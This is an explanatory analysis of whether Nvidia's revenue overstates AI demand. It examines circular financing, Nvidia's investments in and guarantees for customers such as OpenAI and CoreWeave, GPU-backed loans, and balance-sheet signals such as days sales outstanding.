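# Nvidia's revenue as a signal of AI demand: the critiques from circular financing and depreciation

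## What Nvidia's revenue measures and why critics doubt it

The American company Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which many of the largest AI models run. It publishes its revenue every three months, long before anyone can add up what AI users are spending, so investors, journalists and officials use the figure to gauge demand for AI. Critics think it overstates that demand because of where the buyers' money comes from and how long the chips will continue to earn income.

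The latest figures cover the third quarter of fiscal 2027, which ended on October 25, 2026. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier. Data center revenue grew by 110% to $107.6 billion, or 93% of the total.

| | Q3 fiscal 2027 | Q2 fiscal 2027 | Q3 fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8bn | $96.2bn | $57.0bn |
| Gross margin | 74.8% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
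| Operating income | $77.5bn | $63.7bn | $36.0bn |
| Net income | $65.3bn | $59.7bn | $31.9bn |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods. Nvidia's is about 75%, so each dollar of sales costs the company roughly 25 cents to produce.

### From the user to the chip

People who subscribe to a chatbot, and businesses whose software sends requests to a model, pay an AI lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The lab spends much of its money on computing power, most of which it rents from hyperscalers (the largest cloud and data-center owners, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) and neoclouds (younger companies, such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out GPUs). These companies buy servers, often from manufacturers that build Nvidia's chips into finished machines. Some of the spending on GPUs doesn't involve an AI lab. Meta, for example,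 uses GPUs to choose which posts and advertisements people see, so the paying customers are advertisers.

Money also enters the chain between subscribers and Nvidia. Labs raise it from investors, hyperscalers use profits from search, advertising and office software, and neoclouds borrow. On its income statement, Nvidia records chip sales funded by this money in the same way as those funded by subscribers' fees.

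Under American accounting rules, Nvidia records a sale when control of the goods passes to the buyer, generally on shipment or delivery. The buyer may still owe the money, as long as Nvidia judges that payment is probable, and may not yet have electricity to run the goods or anyone to rent them to. A seller that pays its own customer must subtract the payment from revenue unless it receives something distinct of equal value in return. Shares bought at a fair price meet that test, so investing in a customer generally doesn't reduce Nvidia's reported revenue.

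Timing also makes Nvidia's revenue differ from end demand, meaning what the final users of AI services will pay for. Nvidia records the whole price of a server in one quarter, while the cloud company earns it back in rent over years. Suppose users need 100 servers and each lasts five years. If needs stay steady, cloud companies replace 20 a year. If they expect needs to grow by half in the coming year, they order 50 more, for a total of 70. If growth then stops, orders fall back to 20, a drop of more than 70%, although users are paying for more computing than ever. Economists call this the accelerator effect. Because of it, Nvidia's revenue follows the expected growth of AI use more closely than the current amount of use, and a fall in revenue would be weak evidence that users had lost interest.

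Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors in February 2025 that large cloud providers made up about half of data center revenue. If that share still held in the latest quarter, hyperscalers bought about $54 billion of Nvidia's data center products and other customers bought about as much. Those other customers include neoclouds, ordinary companies that run their own machines, and governments that want computing power within their borders, so only part of that half is debt-funded neocloud buying. The two halves are also linked, because hyperscalers rent out many of their chips to AI labs and rent capacity from neoclouds.

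### Three readings of the same number

Nvidia's revenue might be evidence of chips delivered, of buyers' present ability to pay, or of end demand.

Nvidia's revenue is a fairly reliable record of deliveries, but it measures them in dollars. Newer chips cost more and compute more than older ones, so when revenue doubles, the number of chips or the computing power delivered hasn't necessarily doubled.

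Revenue also shows that buyers can currently find the money, much of which comes from lenders. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the Federal Reserve's finding that debt issuance tied to advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, about five times the total for all of 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31% of this year's investment-grade debt issuance by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. Lenders can change their minds within weeks, even if user demand stays the same.

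Most people hope to learn about demand from end users from Nvidia's revenue, but inferring it takes the most steps. The inference holds only if the buyers have forecast correctly and users will eventually pay enough to cover the chips, buildings and power.

A critique can make Nvidia's revenue useless as a measure of end demand without affecting its use as a measure of deliveries. If Nvidia lends a neocloud the full price of a server, the server still adds computing power, so revenue is still almost as useful for estimating how fast the world's AI capacity is growing. But the sale is little evidence of what the neocloud could have afforded by itself. It is even weaker evidence of end demand, because so far only Nvidia has risked money on the expectation that users will want that server.

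Critics press three lines of attack:

- Nvidia invests in its customers, lends to them and guarantees their debts, so some of its revenue starts out as its own money or credit.
- Neoclouds buy GPUs with loans for which the chips serve as collateral, so their orders depend on the confidence of lenders.
- Large buyers spread the cost of chips over more years than the chips may earn money, which flatters the profits that justify further orders; the investor Michael Burry is the best-known proponent of this argument.

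### Circular financing

In vendor financing, the general practice behind the first of these complaints, a seller helps a customer buy its goods by lending to the customer, investing in it or guaranteeing its debts. This becomes circular financing when the seller's money or credit comes back to it as revenue, directly or through other companies.

The Federal Reserve described the pattern in its Financial Stability Report of November 13, 2026. 樊 (2026) paraphrased the passage closely in *美联储重磅报告*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. GPU makers often help AI companies buy chips by guaranteeing the residual value of GPUs that serve as collateral. They promise to make up the difference if the chips later sell for less than an agreed amount. Hyperscalers and GPU designers also often hold shares in the same smaller companies, and the Fed called the resulting dynamic "circular financing."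 The Fed was more concerned about stability than revenue. In a downturn, losses at the smaller companies could spread to the big ones that back them, whose exposure may far exceed the liabilities on their balance sheets.

In a hypothetical example of circular financing, Nvidia pays an AI lab $1 for new shares. The lab pays the dollar to a neocloud to rent GPUs, and the neocloud spends it on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia records $1 of revenue. The hardware cost 25 cents to make, so Nvidia ends up with 25 cents less cash and shares that cost it $1. No AI user has paid anything yet. If the lab later finds paying users, the shares may be worth $1 or more, and Nvidia will have invested early in real demand. If the lab fails, Nvidia will have traded hardware that cost 25 cents to make for worthless shares. Either way, the revenue stays in the earlier quarter's accounts, and any loss appears later on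 a separate line as a write-down of the shares.

In practice, some of Nvidia's money doesn't return to it, because labs also pay salaries and neoclouds pay for land and electricity. Borrowing can also make the resulting revenue larger than Nvidia's investment. For example, the neocloud might borrow $3 from a bank against its rental contract and spend $4 on hardware, so that $1 from Nvidia comes back as $4 of revenue, most of it lenders' money. If Nvidia provides a guarantee instead, it pays no cash unless something goes wrong. Comparing Nvidia's investments with its revenue can therefore understate how many sales depend on its help, but counting every sale to a supported customer as "circular" overstates how much of the money is Nvidia's own.

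Published estimates share that difficulty. In *Circular relationships among AI firms*, Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, identified 972 investment relationships among 1,246 AI companies between 2021 and 2025. They called a relationship circular if the two companies also traded with each other at any time in those five years. Circular deals made up 16.1% of investment deals between AI companies by number and 46.4% by value. In 64% of the circular relationships, the investor supplied the company it invested in, as Nvidia does. The 46.4% includes money from investors who sold the target nothing, because Frost and colleagues counted the value of an entire funding round if one investor in it had a trading relationship with the target. The test also doesn't require a link between a particular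 investment and a particular purchase.

According to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*, the International Monetary Fund attributed $1.4 trillion of circular orders to 14 deals, supported by $650 billion in loans. The orders span the AI sector, and an order becomes revenue only when the goods arrive.

The Fed's headline total of more than $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet obligations at seven large technology companies is mostly the companies' own future rent and orders, so it does not measure the size of circular financing. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the companies' filings and reached $3.18 trillion. Of that, $1.14 trillion was leases yet to start and $1.93 trillion was purchase and supply contracts. Guarantees for other companies came to $115 billion, about 4%. Including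 one very large guarantee that Nvidia signed in August 2026, after the filings' dates, raises the share to about 7%. The guarantee figures are maximum amounts, and most would fall due only if a tenant, developer or lab failed. However, the total leaves out equity stakes, which are half of what the Fed meant by circular financing.

Poor disclosure makes all these numbers less reliable. In June, the BIS warned that companies often reveal little about the terms of such deals and that borrowers might pledge the same asset more than once (Quartz, 2026).

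The economist Dean Baker makes one of the strongest versions of the critics' case. After Jensen Huang, Nvidia's longtime chief executive, resigned in November, Baker (2026) wrote in *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia* that the company "was to a large extent funding the purchases of its chips" through shares, loans and loan guarantees. He expects demand for the chips to fall sharply under a chief executive less willing to make such deals. His claim groups together quite different kinds of support, since a guarantee may back a large purchase without ever costing Nvidia anything. To fund even a quarter of its sales in the latest three months with cash, Nvidia would have needed about $29 billion. Baker extends the argument to Amazon and Alphabet, which own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power, though he accepts that investing in a promising customer is not wrong in itself.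 Only part of the money in those deals reaches Nvidia, because both companies also rent out AI chips of their own design.

According to the trade publication Capacity, defenders of the deals reply that chips are scarce and data centers are enormously expensive, so a package of financing and long-term orders is how companies secure supply. Frost and colleagues draw on the economics of trade credit to argue that a supplier may be a better judge of whom to finance than an outside lender, because it can more easily see how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the customer is growing.

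If Nvidia can sell every chip it can get made, circular financing adds little to its current revenue. A loan to one customer mostly changes who receives the chips, because another buyer would have taken them. Once supply catches up with demand, each financed sale may be one that would not otherwise have happened. Even a shortage shows only that other buyers are waiting, and they may also be spending borrowed money based on forecasts of AI demand.

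### Lucent and Nortel

Critics who expect circular financing to fail usually point to the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers lent customers money to buy more equipment. Given this history, Built In, a technology news site, calls circular financing neither illegal nor new, but it considers the scale of the AI deals new. Lucent, the former equipment arm of AT&T, and its Canadian rival Nortel sold to many young telephone and internet carriers with ambitious plans and little cash. By 2000 Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion in credit.

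Then investors stopped funding the carriers, and dozens went bankrupt. Lucent had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one of them, Winstar, which failed in April 2001. In such a collapse, a supplier that lends to its customers loses both repayments and orders. Lucent's annual revenue fell from about $29 billion in fiscal 2000 to about $12 billion in fiscal 2002. Nortel's fell from about $30 billion in 2000 to less than $11 billion in 2002, and the company lost about $27 billion in 2001.

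The three readings of revenue diverged in this episode. The deliveries had been real, and the cables stayed in the ground. Internet traffic kept growing through the crash, roughly doubling every year, but the carriers had built for much faster growth, and the buyers could no longer pay. Vendor financing made the fall worse but was not its main cause. Lucent's yearly revenue shrank by about $17 billion, twice the credit it had promised over several years, because customers that owed it nothing cut their spending too.

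Nvidia differs from Lucent mainly in its largest customers. The Fed judged that AI investment may soon outpace the telecom boom, but that the hyperscalers' strong cash flows had reduced their need to borrow for it, at least until this year. Lucent's young carriers had no comparable income. Nvidia can also bear larger losses than Lucent could, with $65.3 billion of net income in a single quarter. The labs and neoclouds that need outside money to buy or rent Nvidia's chips are more like Lucent's customers, and how similar they are depends on how much Nvidia has promised them and on what terms.

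## What the deal documents show about Nvidia's financing of its customers

Nvidia supports its customers by buying their shares, promising to rent computing capacity they can't sell, and guaranteeing payments they owe to others. *NVIDIA, the Circle Draws In* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) used Nvidia's filings to compare what the company had promised but not yet paid at the end of each of its last two quarters.

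| Promised, not yet paid | July 26, 2026 | October 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases of shares | $25bn | $20bn |
| Commitments to neoclouds | $36bn | $32bn |
| Guarantees (maximum) | $108.5bn | $118.0bn |

The July column includes the very large guarantee that Nvidia signed in August. On Nvidia's August earnings call, the Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya added up the company's disclosed commitments and reached a larger total, about $500 billion, but that includes Nvidia's promises to buy from its own suppliers.

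### Shares in OpenAI, CoreWeave and other buyers

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for the best-known of these deals. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. (The industry measures data centers by the power they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Nvidia listed the partnership among its highlights for the quarter, but the two companies never turned the investment plan into a binding contract.

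In February 2026 Nvidia agreed instead to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares in a $110 billion funding round. The new investment did not depend on OpenAI deploying a set number of gigawatts, but OpenAI announced at the same time that it would use 5 gigawatts of capacity on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of systems.

The money can also return to Nvidia through a third company. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of Nvidia-powered computing from Microsoft's cloud. Kress said in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI labs by August 2026.

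Nvidia's stakes in neoclouds are smaller. In January 2026 it paid $2 billion for about 23 million CoreWeave shares at $87.20 each, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It also announced a plan with CoreWeave to build more than 5 gigawatts of data centers by 2030.

The market value of Nvidia's stakes is a poor measure of how much cash it has given its customers. Franco found in *Nvidia's $63 billion stock portfolio* that Intel and SpaceX made up about 80% of its listed American shares. SpaceX buys Nvidia's chips for its AI business, but Intel is mainly a chipmaker. The portfolio also more than tripled in value in a quarter when Nvidia changed only one of its eight positions.

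### How much of its sales Nvidia's cash could fund

The abandoned OpenAI plan allows a simple calculation, because both the investment and the purchases were set per gigawatt. Nvidia would have invested $100 billion over 10 gigawatts, or $10 billion per gigawatt. The most that its own money could have contributed to the resulting sales is

largest self-funded share = Nvidia's investment per gigawatt ÷ Nvidia's sales per gigawatt.

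In 2025 Nvidia put its sales at about $35 billion per gigawatt, so $10 billion per gigawatt from Nvidia could have covered at most 29% of OpenAI's purchases from it. On the August 2026 call, Kress gave figures of $25 billion per gigawatt for the Blackwell generation and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. The plan was to start with Vera Rubin, so the best estimate of the limit is 25% ($10 billion ÷ $40 billion). OpenAI would have reached it only by spending all of Nvidia's money on Nvidia's products, and at least $30 billion per gigawatt would still have had to come from elsewhere.

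The same method works for the company as a whole. Nvidia's revenue in the four quarters to July 2026 was about $303 billion. If it had made all of its nearly $50 billion in lab investments that year, and the labs had spent every dollar on Nvidia's products, the investments would have paid for about a sixth of its sales. In the following quarter, Nvidia spent $15.4 billion on stock, equal to 13% of that quarter's revenue. The true percentages must be lower, since labs have other expenses.

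These limits leave out the borrowing that an investment makes possible. Lenders to a neocloud usually pay for most of the hardware and require shareholders to supply the rest. If they advance 80% of the cost, 20 cents from Nvidia allows a dollar of spending. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia recovers its 20 cents once about 27 cents of that dollar is spent on its products. If lenders advance 70%, Nvidia must supply 30 cents and sell 40 cents' worth of products to recover it. Cape Fear Advisors found the same range, 27 to 40 cents before tax, across four CoreWeave credit agreements signed between July 2025 and August 2026.

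So Nvidia can profit from such a deal even if its shares in the customer become worthless, as long as lenders provide the rest of the money and the customer spends enough of it on Nvidia's hardware. That makes the investments fairly safe for Nvidia, as Kress maintains.

### Promises to rent unsold capacity

In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed an order from Nvidia with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Until April 13, 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity in the covered data centers that CoreWeave's other customers don't use. This guarantee makes CoreWeave's income more predictable for lenders. Nvidia pays nothing under the guarantee while other customers use all the capacity, but if they leave, it has to rent back machines it sold to CoreWeave.

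Any large payment under that contract would be unusually direct evidence of weak end demand, because it would mean CoreWeave couldn't find enough other users at an acceptable price.

Nvidia now offers a similar arrangement to other neoclouds. Kress said in August that lenders typically want one customer to commit to a whole data center for many years, while many neoclouds would rather serve a mix of customers. Nvidia therefore promises to pay for part of the capacity whether or not anyone uses it, and in exchange receives a share of the neocloud's revenue above that minimum. Kress said that Nvidia makes no loans and that outside lenders judge each project on its merits. But she also said the promise gives those lenders the confidence to fund the project, so they are partly judging Nvidia's credit.

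By November, Nvidia had tightened the terms. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Nvidia's $32 billion of neocloud commitments now take effect only after the neocloud has arranged financing, installed the equipment and passed acceptance. A neocloud that can't borrow gets no payment from Nvidia, though a lender may still be more willing to fund a project if Nvidia's commitment will begin once the project works. The $118 billion of guarantees have separate conditions.

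### The guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus

Until the summer of 2026, Nvidia's guarantees were small. They covered up to $3.5 billion of some neoclouds' leases on land, power and empty buildings. According to the newsletter The State of AI, the Morgan Stanley analyst Joseph Moore described Nvidia's direct credit exposure as mostly limited to a couple of smaller neoclouds six days before the company disclosed a guarantee thirty times as large.

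The new guarantee supports a campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a company backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, is building the campus for OpenAI. The guarantee covers about 4.25 gigawatts and is capped at $105 billion. The older $3.5 billion and a further $9.5 billion added by October bring the total to $118 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had paid nothing under any of these guarantees.

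Nvidia's exposure on each building starts when the building is ready for use and OpenAI's 20-year lease on it begins. Nvidia expects the first lease to begin in its fiscal 2029, which starts in early 2028. It pays only if OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying rent. It would then owe the difference between the lease's guaranteed minimum value and whatever a new tenant or a sale brings in. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia, but that promise may be worth little, since OpenAI would by then be insolvent or failing to pay its rent.

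Nvidia's exposure under the guarantee shrinks as OpenAI pays rent, and it can end early. In *NVIDIA, the Circle at Rest*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) counted nine events that would release Nvidia, three of which depend on a credit rating. Nvidia has blacked out the required ratings in the public version of the contract. One release comes when OpenAI earns a satisfactory rating, which the paper notes Nvidia doesn't control. So the guarantee is most likely to last if OpenAI's finances stay weak.

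The calculation used for equity doesn't work here, because Nvidia hands over no cash at the start and the guarantee covers the buildings and their power supply, not the chips. At $40 billion per gigawatt, filling the campus with Vera Rubin systems would bring Nvidia about $170 billion of revenue. Although $105 billion is 62% of that revenue, Nvidia would not be funding 62% of its own sales.

A better estimate of the guarantee's cost multiplies the chance of default by the loss if it happens. If OpenAI has a one-in-ten chance of defaulting when the exposure is at its maximum, and new tenants cover half of the guaranteed value, the expected cost is 0.1 × 0.5 × $105 billion, or about $5 billion, which is 3% of the hardware revenue. The real risk is probably worse, because OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, and other tenants would then be scarce too. The rating agency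 S&P made its own estimate building by building, and adds $4.2 billion to Nvidia's debt in fiscal 2029, rising to about $37.7 billion in fiscal 2032.

Neither figure measures how many sales depend on the guarantee. None of the $170 billion depends on it if SB Energy could have financed the campus without Nvidia, but all of it might if SB Energy could not have done so.

The leases in the Ohio deal haven't begun, so the deal explains almost none of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter. It matters much more for the forecasts that investors base on that revenue.

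### The dispute over whose credit counts

In November 2025 Nvidia sent Wall Street analysts a seven-page memo denying that it engaged in vendor financing. The denial is true only if vendor financing means only loans. MishTalk, a financial blog, relayed objections from the short sellers Jim Chanos and Michael Burry. After Nvidia disclosed the Ohio terms, Burry accused investors of "whistling past the graveyard," Webull reported.

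Ed Zitron, one of the AI industry's harshest critics, argues in *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing* (Where's Your Ed At) that everything Nvidia has done for three years has served to sell its chips or to create demand for computing from its customers. But he also says hyperscalers account for 50% to 60% of Nvidia's GPU sales. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, reports that hyperscalers brought in $60.1 billion in the latest quarter, or 56% of Nvidia's data center revenue. Most hyperscalers can pay for those chips from their own profits.

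The State of AI makes a narrower and stronger criticism, which is that Nvidia's credit helps persuade lenders to fund the buildings in Ohio. For circular financing, that matters more than who pays the rent, which everyone agrees is supposed to be OpenAI.

In August, Kress largely accepted the description but disputed its importance. She acknowledged that "some will call this circular financing" and said the labs were growing faster than their credit could support. In her view, they have plenty of customers and lack only computing power and the long financial record that lenders want. If a lab fails, Nvidia's systems can serve someone else. In *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*, Morningstar was "pleased" with Nvidia's disclosures and its reasons for the commitments. Good disclosure helps investors judge Nvidia's risk, but it doesn't show how many chips the labs would have bought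 without Nvidia's support.

Kress's point about reusing the hardware is strongest if one lab fails while others do well. Reuse would offer much less protection if AI users in general spent less than expected, because the other labs and neoclouds would also have spare machines.

### What OpenAI can afford

OpenAI has existing and planned commitments for about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing, according to Kress. Huang put the full cost of a modern gigawatt at about $60 billion, of which $40 billion goes to Nvidia. If the Nvidia equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts 20, each gigawatt costs $9 billion a year, including $8 billion for the Nvidia equipment. Twelve gigawatts would then cost about $108 billion a year before electricity, interest and the landlords' profit. Some of this capacity is older, cheaper systems, so the total is somewhat lower.

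OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025, to about $13 billion, and in March 2026 it reported taking in $2 billion a month. A year at that rate would cover less than a quarter of the $108 billion. To match that amount by the end of 2030, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow about 37% a year from its March level. Its revenue has recently grown much faster than that, but OpenAI also has to pay its staff and has agreed to buy many gigawatts of chips from AMD and Broadcom.

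OpenAI's revenue would be enough to support its commitments if it met its own forecasts. CNBC reported in February 2026 that the company was telling investors to expect more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030. The critics are right that its March revenue could not support those commitments. Kress's defense depends on growth that hasn't happened yet, though OpenAI has until 2030 to deploy all of the capacity.

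### Would the customers have bought anyway?

A contract records what each party promised, so it can't show what a customer would have done without the deal. Other evidence helps a little in answering that question.

Nvidia's supply shortage suggests that many of its sales would survive without its financial backing. In August Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in the next fiscal year, while supply would allow growth of about 70%. She expected labs that need Nvidia's backing to provide roughly a quarter of that business. If this year's revenue is 100, customers want 200 next year and Nvidia can deliver 170, of which about 42 would go to the supported labs. If those labs bought nothing without support, revenue would be at most 158, which is 7% below Nvidia's plan but 58% above this year's level. This estimate relies on customers' forecasts, which may be too high,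 especially if buyers order extra during a shortage or are counting on renting capacity to the labs.

Lenders' behavior suggests the opposite, at least for the labs. In August Nvidia announced that six investment firms, including Apollo and Goldman Sachs, would raise more than $500 billion to finance AI computing. Nvidia reportedly offered to cover up to 25% of each deal if the equipment's value fell. By mid-November none of the loans had closed, and Cape Fear Advisors relayed press reports that lenders wanted more protection. Meanwhile, four of the six firms agreed to take part in a $40 billion lease of computing equipment for SpaceX, relying mainly on SpaceX's own investment-grade credit. Lenders were evidently willing to finance AI hardware, but not yet to accept the labs' credit on the terms Nvidia offered.

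The third quarter is a weak test of what happens when Nvidia tightens its financing terms. In August, Kress expected customers other than hyperscalers to drive most of the quarter's growth. Tunguz reports that their share of data center revenue instead slipped from 45.3% to 44.1% as Nvidia tightened its terms. Their purchases still rose from about $40 billion to $47.5 billion. Tunguz calls this group neoclouds and labs, but Nvidia's category also includes industrial companies and other businesses that buy their own machines. Deliveries come months after financing, so the full effect of the stricter terms may not have appeared yet.

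Without support, some customers might also have bought the same amount of computing from another supplier. The Ohio campus must use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively, according to company commentary quoted by Jon Peddie Research. OpenAI is designing its own chip, so the guarantee may have won Nvidia a sale that would otherwise have gone to a rival design. In that case, Nvidia's revenue would overstate how much buyers would favor its chips without that support, but not the demand for AI. CoreWeave, by contrast, uses only Nvidia GPUs because its contracts with customers require them, according to its annual report, cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *NVIDIA, The Fourth House*. Those customers chose Nvidia, but CoreWeave still needed investors and lenders to pay for the chips.

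## What balance sheets show about borrowed money, unpaid bills and inventory

The accounts of neoclouds such as CoreWeave show that they borrow heavily to buy GPUs. Critics also look for warning signs in Nvidia's accounts, mainly in the bills its customers haven't paid, its inventory and its orders from suppliers.

### How a GPU-backed loan works

Terms vary, but a typical loan secured on GPUs follows these steps:

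1. A customer, such as Microsoft or an AI lab, agrees to rent a set amount of computing for several years. It usually has to pay whether or not it uses the machines.
2. The neocloud sets up a separate company to hold the rental contract and buy the GPUs. This keeps them out of reach of the neocloud's other creditors if it goes bankrupt.
3. Lenders advance perhaps 70% to 80% of the cost as the machines arrive. They take the GPUs and the contract as collateral, and the neocloud pays the rest.
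4. The customer's rent goes into an account that the lenders control. It covers running costs first, then interest and repayments, and the neocloud receives whatever remains.
5. The separate company repays the loan on a fixed schedule, often over about five years. If it stops paying, the lenders can take the GPUs and the contract.

The contract is usually better collateral than the GPUs. GPUs lose value quickly, and a lender that seized tens of thousands of them would probably have to sell when other lenders were selling too. A promise from Microsoft to pay for five years doesn't depend on the resale price of GPUs.

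CoreWeave's borrowing costs have fallen steeply. Its first large GPU-backed loan, in 2023, had an interest rate 9.62 percentage points above the benchmark. The gap was 4 points on a loan in July 2025 and 2.25 points on an investment-grade loan of $8.5 billion in March 2026. Better customers explain only part of the fall, because the July 2025 loan financed a contract with OpenAI, which did not have an investment-grade rating. Lenders had also become more comfortable with this kind of debt. That makes it easier for neoclouds to buy from Nvidia, even if AI users spend no more than before.

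### What happens when the rental contract ends

Suppose a neocloud buys 25,000 GPUs at $40,000 each, including the rest of the server, for a total of $1 billion. It borrows 75% of that at 10% interest and repays the loan in five equal annual payments. Each payment is

$750 million × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) ≈ $198 million.

If customers rent the GPUs 80% of the time, the neocloud sells 25,000 × 8,760 × 0.8, or about 175 million, GPU-hours a year. It therefore needs about $1.13 per GPU-hour to cover debt service alone. At 60% use, it would need $1.51. With 80% use and a 6% interest rate, it would need $1.02. The lower rate has a limited effect because most of the money repays the loan itself.

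Suppose electricity, space and staff cost another $0.70 per rented hour, and the customer has signed a three-year contract at $2.50 an hour. When the contract ends, the market rent has dropped to $1.50.

| Per year | Years 1–3, at $2.50 | Years 4–5, at $1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $438m | $263m |
| Running costs | $123m | $123m |
| Loan payments | $198m | $198m |
| Left for the neocloud | $117m | −$58m |

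The neocloud breaks even at $1.83, so a 27% fall in rent is enough to leave it short. By then it has received about $350 million on its original $250 million. Unless the parent company has guaranteed the loan, the neocloud may prefer to let the lenders take the GPUs. The lenders are still owed about $343 million. At the new rent, they would need almost three more years of income to recover it with interest, which would require the chips to earn rent for about six years in all.

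Lenders can avoid most of this risk by requiring repayment before the contract ends. If the loan is repaid over three years, the annual payment rises to about $302 million, or $1.72 per GPU-hour. The neocloud keeps only about $14 million a year until the contract ends, but afterwards it owns the GPUs free of debt. If it then rented them out at $1.50 an hour, it would recover its $250 million during the fifth year. The shorter loan moves most of the risk of falling rents from the lenders to the neocloud's shareholders.

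Nvidia's revenue looks the same under both loans, because falling rents affect it only later, when the neocloud wants to borrow for its next order. A neocloud's purchases are therefore most reliable as evidence of end demand when the contract behind them lasts as long as the loan and the customer can pay from its own income.

### CoreWeave's debt and customers

CoreWeave ended 2025 with about $21 billion of debt. It paid about $1.2 billion in interest that year, or 24 cents of every dollar of its $5.1 billion in revenue. It made a small operating loss before interest, partly because it was spending on data centers that had not yet opened.

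CoreWeave's order backlog, the value of signed contracts it has yet to fulfill, was $66.8 billion, or about three times its debt. The backlog is reassuring only if customers can pay and CoreWeave can build what it has sold, which will require more borrowing. In February 2026 CoreWeave planned $30 billion to $35 billion of capital spending for the year and expected revenue of $12 billion to $13 billion. Even if it spent all of that revenue on new equipment, it would need investors and lenders to cover more than half of the plan.

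Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. CoreWeave's backlog was less concentrated, with contracts worth up to $22.4 billion from OpenAI and $14.2 billion from Meta. But OpenAI is a financially weaker customer than Microsoft or Meta because it depends on growth and investors to pay its bills.

Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, relied much less than CoreWeave on GPU-backed loans in 2025. It raised more than $4 billion that year by selling convertible notes, bonds that investors can exchange for shares. The notes paid only 1% to 3% interest because buyers hoped to profit from a rising share price. Nebius therefore had a lower interest bill for its size than CoreWeave, but its ability to buy GPUs depended more on the stock market. This difference may not last, because when Nebius signed a contract worth at least $17.4 billion with Microsoft in September 2025,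 it said it would pay for the equipment partly with debt secured on that contract.

The critics are right that these companies could not buy on nearly this scale from their own income, but the companies contribute less to Nvidia's total revenue than their prominence suggests. If two-thirds of CoreWeave's planned capital spending went to Nvidia, in line with Huang's figures for a gigawatt, that would be about $22 billion a year, or 5% of Nvidia's revenue at its latest quarterly rate. A loss of confidence among lenders would hurt Nvidia much more if it spread from one neocloud to all of them and to the AI labs.

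### How long Nvidia waits to be paid

A supplier whose customers are short of money often has to wait longer for it. Analysts measure the wait with days sales outstanding (DSO), which is unpaid customer bills divided by the quarter's revenue, times the days in the quarter. For the quarter that ended in July 2026, the balance sheet published by NVIDIA (2026) gives

$63.1 billion ÷ $96.2 billion × 91 ≈ 60 days.

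Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results* reported 53 days for October 2025, down from 54 in the previous quarter. The figures for the quarters in between are calculated from Nvidia's balance sheets and cash flow statement. The last column below shows the same calculation for inventory, which is divided by the quarter's cost of goods.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Unpaid bills | DSO | Inventory | Days of inventory |
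|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0bn | $33.4bn | 53 | $19.8bn | 119 |
| January 2026 | $68.1bn | $38.5bn | 51 | $21.4bn | 114 |
| April 2026 | $81.6bn | $40.7bn | 45 | $25.8bn | 115 |
| July 2026 | $96.2bn | $63.1bn | 60 | $31.6bn | 119 |

In August, Tunguz (2026) linked the jump in Nvidia's days sales outstanding (DSO) from 45 to 60 to the company's efforts to fund buyers other than hyperscalers. He also wrote that DSO had stayed between 43 and 46 days for eight quarters, which conflicts with the 53 and 54 days that Nvidia reported in 2025. April's 45 days was unusually low. At 60 days, customers owed Nvidia about $15 billion more than they would have at April's pace, and about $7 billion more than at the pace of October 2025.

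Kress attributed the increase to longer payment terms for customers with investment-grade credit ratings. If that explains the increase, the practice differs from Lucent's loans to young carriers, because Nvidia was giving more time to the customers most likely to pay. Longer terms are still a form of vendor financing, since a customer with an extra month to pay has in effect received a one-month loan.

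Even companies with excellent credit ratings can prefer to pay later, possibly because AI spending is straining their finances. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time since it went public, according to 龙 in *英伟达CDS创纪录飙升，甲骨文遭降级*.

DSO can also rise when customers take no longer to pay. If every customer pays after exactly half a quarter, DSO is about 45 days when sales are even across the quarter and 55 days when 60% of them fall in the second half. Nvidia was shipping more each month, so this timing may explain some of the July increase.

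DSO also doesn't reveal much about neoclouds, because Nvidia often sells to server manufacturers, which owe it the money even if a neocloud is slow to pay them. Four direct customers owed a significant portion of Nvidia's unpaid bills in October 2025, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025), so a change in payment terms for one of them could move Nvidia's overall DSO.

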